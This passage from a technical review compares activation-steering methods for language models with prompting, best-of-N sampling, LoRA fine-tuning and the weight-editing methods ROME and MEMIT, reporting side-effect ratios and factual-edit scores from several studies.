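Someone who wants less sycophantic replies can also ask for them in a prompt. Yang and colleagues found that activation methods beat a written prompt only when they also caused more side effects. An output metric is meant to reduce side effects, so a corrected step might do better. To test this, researchers would need to match the corrected step with a prompt on judged free text, then compare how each affects other behaviours.

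Neither Picozzi nor Entesari and colleagues made this comparison, and the five methods compared with FishBack also alter activations. Best-of-N is the only baseline in these studies that works on whole responses without changing the model. It takes about half as long as MISVO for the same number of samples, so in a comparison at equal time it could draw about twice as many.

Fine-tuning is the other obvious alternative to steering. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form that uses relatively little compute, trains small matrices that are added to the model's weights. Entesari and colleagues leave for future work a comparison with LoRA adapters fitted to each prompt, and they don't claim that steering is preferable.

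Picozzi used the Fisher metric in LoRA training, but did not compare that training with steering. On Pythia-410M, the standard optimiser Adam caused 60 to 250 times as much off-target change as natural-gradient training. On Pythia-70M, a tuned optimiser with an explicit penalty on KL divergence caused only 1.57 times as much. The models and settings differ, but the contrast suggests that large ratios are partly due to baselines with no protection against side effects. Picozzi's flat steering steps also lack such protection. In the LoRA experiment, Picozzi also measured performance on related tasks and general abilities, and found no support for a broader benefit.

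The closest comparison with weight editing is a test of 100 factual edits on GPT-2 XL. Picozzi's method scored 100 on a combined measure of whether the new fact appears, survives rephrasing and leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. The weight-editing methods ROME and MEMIT scored 85.8 and 70.8. But Picozzi's method computes a new step for each query and acts only when the prompt contains the subject's name, which happened for 0.2% of the prompts about neighbouring facts. This rule protects those facts whichever metric the step uses. It also matched only 32% of alternative names for the subjects. Picozzi presents the scores as context, not as a ranking of the methods.
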